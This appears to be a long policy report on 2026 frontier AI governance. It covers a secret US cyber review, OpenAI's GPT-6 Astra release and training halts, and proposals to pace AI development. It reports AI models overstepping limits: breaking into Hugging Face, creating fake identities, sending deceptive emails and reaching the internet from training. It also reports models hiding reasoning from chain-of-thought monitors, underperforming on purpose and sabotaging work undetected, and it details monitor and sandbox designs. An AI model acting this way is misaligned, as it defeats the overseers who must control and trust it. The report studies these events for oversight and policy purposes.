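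The best reply to the case for a long delay is that attackers have other models. Chinese companies publish open-weight models close to the American frontier, and the framework exempts open models. Anthropic had also put Fable 5 back on public sale on July 1, so for the last eight days of the preview anyone could buy access to a safeguarded model in the same class as GPT-5.6. Holding back GPT-5.6 during those days protected people only if its safeguards were worse than Fable's. The wait also hurt defenders, and OpenAI objected that the process "keeps the best tools" from them. These points weaken the case for a long delay, though they don't count against testing the safeguards.

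Supporters also want testers with no commercial stake to check the companies' work. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Sol took two of the 19. The models' behaviour included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about the products customers use. They better support the argument that government testers can find behaviour a company in a hurry might miss.

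Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the June order and wanted Congress to make such protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Two months later, his group attacked the decision to keep the framework secret. The two positions are consistent, because anyone who relies on the government to restrain companies needs to know what it is asking of them.

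### Secret criteria and favouritism

Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. The Center for American Progress warns that, before an election, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and reject the Democratic National Committee. The center says the administration could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model will say as a condition of release.

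These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank offers no evidence that any of them has happened. It concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It is suspicious because of the administration's record of punishing opponents and the administration's long legal fight with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. Secrecy makes that suspicion hard to dispel, because neither a rejected company nor an honest official can show whether the company was treated fairly.

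Defenders of the secrecy reply that detailed hacking tests could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts this point in part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." He is right, because a hacker would learn nothing useful from the name of the reviewing office, the rules for choosing partners or a procedure for appeals.

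The review can also favour some companies unintentionally. The three companies that commented on the draft know what to prepare for, while companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the review, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports. Makers of open models, which are exempt, fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But the exemption also spares them the wait, which could help them catch up. Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer, since a bank is more likely than a small software company to care about official approval.

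Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* is more charitable about motives. It calls the moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and describes them as improvisation by labs and officials. That explanation fits June, when the government had to deal with a powerful model and had no procedure for it, but it is a weaker excuse for October, when the procedure had existed for ten weeks.

The critics disagree on a remedy. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objects to the burden as well as the secrecy, and thinks Trump's system will be more arbitrary than Biden's. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for more government power,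 including the authority to block risky training.

### Abilities the public lacks

Even a fair and open review would give the developer, some officials and the partners they have chosen an advantage over everyone else, because only they can use the newest model during the review. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, also breaks into foreign computer networks. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model it is reviewing, but any such rules are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials may use the model to find flaws and keep them for their own attacks.

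Short review periods also add up. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 60 days and the government gets each one 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The government then has a better model than the public half the time, even though each review lasts only 30 days. Any period reserved for trusted partners adds to the public's wait.

Supporters of a review can reply that somebody always has a new model first. Without a review, only the developer has it, often for months, and the developer's managers are unelected. Giving officials and outside defenders early access spreads the model's capabilities among more people. That is a good answer to people who worry mainly about private power. It is less convincing about state power, because the state can also prosecute, spy on and regulate the people it has an advantage over. A government rejection may also shut a customer out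 of every leading American model, while a customer rejected by one company can try a competitor.

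## GPT-6 Astra: a public release, withheld functions and halted training

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, reserved the model's strongest hacking functions for vetted users, and repeatedly stopped parts of its research. For the GPT-5.6 preview, it had restricted only who could use the finished model. The research stops applied to training and testing because those were the stages at which OpenAI had lost control of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

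| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| July or August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Made the two-week pause public and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
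| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| September 3 | Began to release GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines for safety cases |
| October 1 | Ended the September halt |
| November 5 | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber |
| November 18 | Published its rules for moving a model from training to release |
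| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Five stops to research and training

OpenAI announced some of these stops together, which makes them hard to count. Its own accounts describe five, and several overlapped:

1. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one.
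2. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
3. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large run restarted on August 28. This was apparently the "largest planned" run that the company had described as on hold ten days earlier. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1.
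4. From August 7, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Many jobs were still waiting on August 18, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.
5. From September 20 to October 1, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 recounts.

Only the September halt has public start and end dates. OpenAI did not give dates for the two-week pause or explain whether it had chosen that length in advance or had needed that long. The other stops ended one job at a time.

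According to Fortune (2026), the pause announced in August was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. None of the halts covered the whole company. Smaller training runs continued in August, and during the September halt OpenAI added the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to Astra's safety documentation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping entirely.

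### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more testing, it decided by September 1 that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.6 Sol was at this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level, and either is enough:

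- It finds *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, and builds working attacks on them. It must be able to do this for flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

Since Astra was Critical and not just High, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place during development as well as before release.

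Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-day flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

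Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser, which Sol had not managed by itself in OpenAI's tests before the GPT-5.6 preview. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

These examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems and no human help. Either OpenAI had more evidence than it described on September 1, or it favored the stricter rating. The V8 test scores came from a version of Astra with the access that vetted defenders get. They measure what the model can do, which is right for a capability threshold, but they don't show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

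### Safeguards against users and against the model

OpenAI planned for two ways Astra could cause serious harm. A criminal might use it to attack somebody, or the model might take unauthorised action that nobody had asked for, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The first danger comes from outsiders using a public product, but the second exists as soon as staff run the model, so it also justified restrictions on internal use.

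OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about three times in five, though real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check requests, and it gives accounts that look risky a version of the model that refuses a wider range of questions.

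OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their tasks. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its models had attacked Hugging Face and added *honeypots*, decoy targets meant to reveal such attacks. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

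Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to describe the limits of these alignment results more fully. A model that never fails a test may still be unreliable elsewhere, and it may behave better than usual if it recognises the test. This is a particular concern with the honeypots, because OpenAI had designed them around an incident it was also training its models not to repeat.

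The same document reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before it acts. Astra controls these notes better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text, which would have been a more serious problem.

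OpenAI released Astra anyway. It pointed out that most of these findings came from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. The reply is reasonable, but the two results together are less reassuring than they look, because a model would produce fewer alerts whether it behaved better or hid its misbehaviour better. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

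### Which functions went to whom

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow over the next few days, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses came first so that they could repair flaws in their systems. This gave defenders a head start of days, compared with nine weeks under Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

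OpenAI meant the restriction on functions to last longer. Most customers got Astra for coding, research and office work, with safeguards that blocked advanced hacking. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions at launch, and OpenAI planned to give them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI began building up to this arrangement in April, when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests and is available only to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what a model can do to checking who is using it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) records that a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber began on May 7, two weeks after GPT-5.5's public release. OpenAI launched Daybreak, an access program with two tiers,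 alongside GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI used that model to find a serious flaw in Chrome and reported it to Google.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, nine weeks after Astra's release began. The longer gap is consistent with the higher rating, but defenders may not have had to wait, since Daybreak Blue was supposed to give them Astra's advanced functions in the meantime. On its *Safety* news page, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". Alignment matters as much as vetting customers when a model does security work on its own, because even a trustworthy customer can't prevent the model from exceeding its instructions.

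Restricting Astra's functions uses up some of the head start that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt tasks unrelated to security, especially when an agent works for a long time. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a program uses Astra through the API, no user is there to review the action, so the task stops. Companies that have built automated processes on the model will see this as a product fault, and OpenAI will face commercial pressure to loosen the monitor. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards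 to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### What had to change before training resumed

The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure its full hacking ability. OpenAI responded by setting new requirements for research itself, which had to be met before training could resume.

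The first requirement was stronger isolation. OpenAI isolated jobs that run model-written code from the internet and from one another, and removed shared services that a model might exploit. It designed the controls so that a model could not escape by breaking through a single barrier.

OpenAI also had to monitor much more of its models' activity. Before July, it mainly monitored the training runs and internal coding agents it considered riskiest, and left many other jobs in which models used tools unmonitored. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and from August 7 for every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning over the whole session. The monitoring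 uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

Finally, OpenAI required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, having previously relied more on checks of the finished model. It began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training, including training models to be honest about their actions and to stop exploiting weaknesses in its grading.

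On August 28, OpenAI judged that the requirements for its large run were in place. On September 20, an agent in training that should have had no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot.

日本時事新聞 reported that the new monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company had announced in August that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, staff exceeded that limit by about two hours.

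OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had recently disclosed other cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026). This condition did not include a test that the safeguards had to pass. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, so that if one failed, the other would still keep a model offline. Training resumed after eleven days.

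In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop research jobs. A central system connects all research jobs in which models produce output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and it also halts the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people spend deciding how to respond to an alert. For the kind of failure seen in September, a job now stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

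### GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra released

On September 28, while training was still halted, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

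Customers pay partly for persistence, because an agent that meets an error and tries another route finishes more work than one that gives up. When the obstacle is a safety restriction, however, trying another route means breaking the rule. A developer has to teach the model to tell restrictions from ordinary errors, and a version that is better at finishing tasks can be worse at this. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure may have come from the same training that made it more useful, so it was not a sign that OpenAI had neglected alignment since GPT-6 Astra, which the company had called its most aligned model.

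The delay applied to one model. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and by November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. *AI #195* (November 2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

How the released version differs from the shelved one must mostly be inferred. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra implies that it judged the model to have met the bar its predecessor missed. But Jain's statement gave no test scores and did not describe the bar, so even excellent results for GPT-6.2 would not show how much had improved since GPT-6.1. Whether OpenAI corrected the shelved model with further training or replaced it with a different one cannot be determined from the version number.

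### From a training run to a public release

The procedure that came out of these months has a check at each step:

1. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, OpenAI wants documentation of its technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.
2. During research, a virtual machine and a network boundary back up the model's sandbox. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, to find holes before a model in training does.
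3. Before staff can use the model for real work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow it. OpenAI replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved, and installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Astra also went through a first period of restricted staff use before more employees could use it as a coding agent.
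4. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outsiders test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use, in case the model's behaviour has changed.
5. After release, OpenAI looks for dangerous patterns across accounts as well as in single conversations, and investigates any failed safeguard even if nobody was harmed.

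OpenAI relies more on isolation during research and more on classifiers and the model's own behaviour after public release, because it can't isolate a product that a billion people use. Research needs strict controls partly because it can involve larger experiments than most customers would run, with too many agents for anyone to read everything they do. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

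OpenAI hopes the documentation in the first step will become a safety case. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training", divides it into smaller claims about each barrier, and attaches evidence to every one. An event like the one on September 20 would then disprove a particular claim, and reviewers could see which other conclusions had depended on it. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It was still writing the full framework when it published the guidelines.

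### Did the conditions hold OpenAI back?

OpenAI made real sacrifices to impose these restrictions. It stopped some work on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also withheld a finished upgrade the day before its annual developer conference, four weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

Pausing training was a sacrifice, but the companies' motives remain unclear. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share sales during the pauses and seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in avoiding another break-in. If anything, that interest makes the pauses more believable, but it may weaken once the shares are sold.

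Written conditions influenced these decisions less than the sequence of events suggests. The Preparedness Framework did not obviously require the two-week pause, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were neither rated Critical nor being prepared for release to customers. The September halt was a response to an accident. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet an alignment standard, while the framework's thresholds concern capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework. Anthropic's slowdown in November also went beyond what its policy required.

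Astra's Critical rating is the clearest case of a written threshold taking effect. On the day of its first finding, OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused only the work that fell short of them. Twenty-five days later, it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A conditional policy is supposed to work this way, if the judgement is sound. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark, so readers can't tell how close the decision was or how much weight the company gave to the decline in monitorability.

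The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank that promotes international standards for AI, grants that OpenAI disclosed unusually well, including facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the Critical threshold on its own scale and applies it to itself, so outsiders can't tell whether the rating matches any other developer's. With GPT-5.6, the government could judge the company from outside, but by a secret standard.

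Outsiders examined parts of OpenAI's work, but only at a late stage. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports, all after the damage was done. Outside testers see a model before its release, but only once training is over. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree, but OpenAI's leadership can still reject its advice on safeguards. The published procedure gives no outsider a vote on whether a halted training run may restart.

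## The 2026 plans to slow the building of stronger models

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments the legal power to block the deployment of dangerous models. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted governments to be able to block training as well. The June proposal listed automated AI research among four catastrophic risks, but blocking a release does little to reduce that risk, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to design and test its successor. The plans of late 2026 therefore restrict how companies build models. Their supporters use the term *pacing* for limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping development.

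### The employees' letter of July

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

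The letter called for the ability to slow down but left open when to use it, so all training and releases could continue. This helps explain its broad support, since it could appeal both to people who want a slowdown now and to people who think one might be needed in five years, and a company could endorse it without giving anything up. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is more specific. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction.

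### Amodei's three steps of September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for starting now. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He treated the break-in as a problem for the whole industry, since milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

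His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
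3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. It doesn't slow development by itself, but the other two steps depend on it. With all three in place, companies would still train models and make technical progress, and Amodei expected that progress to still seem fast. But companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and the evaluators would have to confirm that they had.

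Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believed that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically capable, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

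That argument is good for alignment research but weaker for the other purposes of a delay. Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, and legislators did not need to see a misbehaving model to start deliberating in 2023.

### Why Amodei rejects a general pause

In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

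The AI Futures Project disagrees with Dario Amodei about the order of events. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He says it should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his proposal, if China's leaders were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

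Much of this dispute is about how long alignment will take. Amodei writes as if a year or two of good work could make the risk very small. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no slowdown within one country could be long enough. Nobody has an established way to estimate how much alignment research is left, and past progress is a poor guide because each generation of models behaves in new ways. Amodei's error would be the worse one, because the companies would have built something they cannot control. If Lifland is wrong, the world gets the benefits of AI some years late, and people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. The main counterargument is Amodei's fear of an authoritarian lead, which Lifland's plan addresses only if the United States can restart quickly after talks fail.

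### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30 and outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
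3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days must pass before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) called the waiting period the first proposed by the head of a frontier company. In a second post, Parekh (2026) argued that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train and had received the least attention. Under them, an agency could stop a company from training a model at all if it judged the safeguards too weak, even if no disaster was imminent.

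In September, Amodei had considered pacing frontier development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing slows careful and careless companies alike. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on computing. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting chips and hours, whereas thresholds require somebody to judge whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities, and companies will dispute those judgments.

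Anthropic's experience supports the AI Futures Project here. The company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February partly because capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. An agency with no product to sell would have no conflict of interest in judging those thresholds, but it would have the same inconclusive tests. It could still do better than Anthropic did by putting the burden of proof on the company, as Anthropic's policy did at the release of Claude Opus 4.

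### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators in September and had begun working with them by the end of November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They could correct a weakness in most of the earlier cases, in which outsiders knew only what a developer chose to report. But Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily and could stop doing so, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Amodei's third principle would remove that option by making access a legal duty.

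Anthropic also postponed *pre-training* of its next model. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The run was due in November but was delayed by at least six weeks, to January 2027 at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

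The third measure is a trial waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can use it for safety and security work from the start.

Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already left the main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were moving, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. It is keeping general releases of new frontier models on hold until its classifiers against misuse improve. Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

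| Measure | What it slows | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones | Capabilities research with older models |
| Proposed capability thresholds | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Models below the thresholds, or with adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of its own new frontier models to improve later ones | Safety and security work with the new model |
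| Anthropic's pre-training delay | One large training run | Research towards that run, and work on existing models |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Public access to new frontier models | Sales of released models, and internal use of new ones |

The table helps explain why the delay to pre-training may matter less than it sounds. Researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so they can train a better model in January than they would have trained in November. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

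### How much a waiting period slows things down

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long it takes to build each generation of models. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each one, cannot start without the newest model's help, and does nothing useful during the wait.

| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations per year | Cut in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | – |
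| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 | 43% |

On these assumptions, the wait proposed for law slows new generations three to four times as much as Anthropic's trial does.

The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model, which has already passed its own waiting period and may be nearly as useful to them as the new one. If the previous model lets work proceed at three quarters of full speed, a 60-day wait delays the work by 15 days instead of 60, and the cuts for the three waiting periods fall to about 3, 11 and 16 percent. A developer could reduce the cuts further by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a significantly more capable model.

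Lifland's estimates take such things into account. Under the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the model's inputs are partly judgement. Lifland still values the trial because it gives a company practice at pacing before longer waits are needed.

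In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, a generous count because it assumes that nothing useful happens during any of them. He finds it indefensible that Amodei supports longer waits but will not adopt them until competitors must do the same. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

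Anthropic usually answers that the least careful developers would then set the pace. That is a reason not to stop for years, but a poor reason to choose 14 days over 60, since Anthropic had just shown that it could postpone its next model by six weeks. The measure also falls far short of Amodei's own aim. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but by Lifland's estimates even the wait he wants required by law would gain only a few months.

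### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI proposed to limit the models themselves. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they would let developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too quick, because a limit that rises only when a developer meets a condition can still hold for a long time if the condition is hard to meet. The two principles leave open how hard it would be.

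The yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts. Testers show the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next (in practice, each token). For a text of *n* words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

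perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the product of those probabilities is 1/128, and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or *pretraining loss*, which is about 1.2 in this example.

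overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures that OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit themselves to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

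Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. It is also a number, unlike a standard such as "adequate safeguards." Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. But perplexity compares models with one another and does not directly measure how smart a model is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

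### Kaplan's objections

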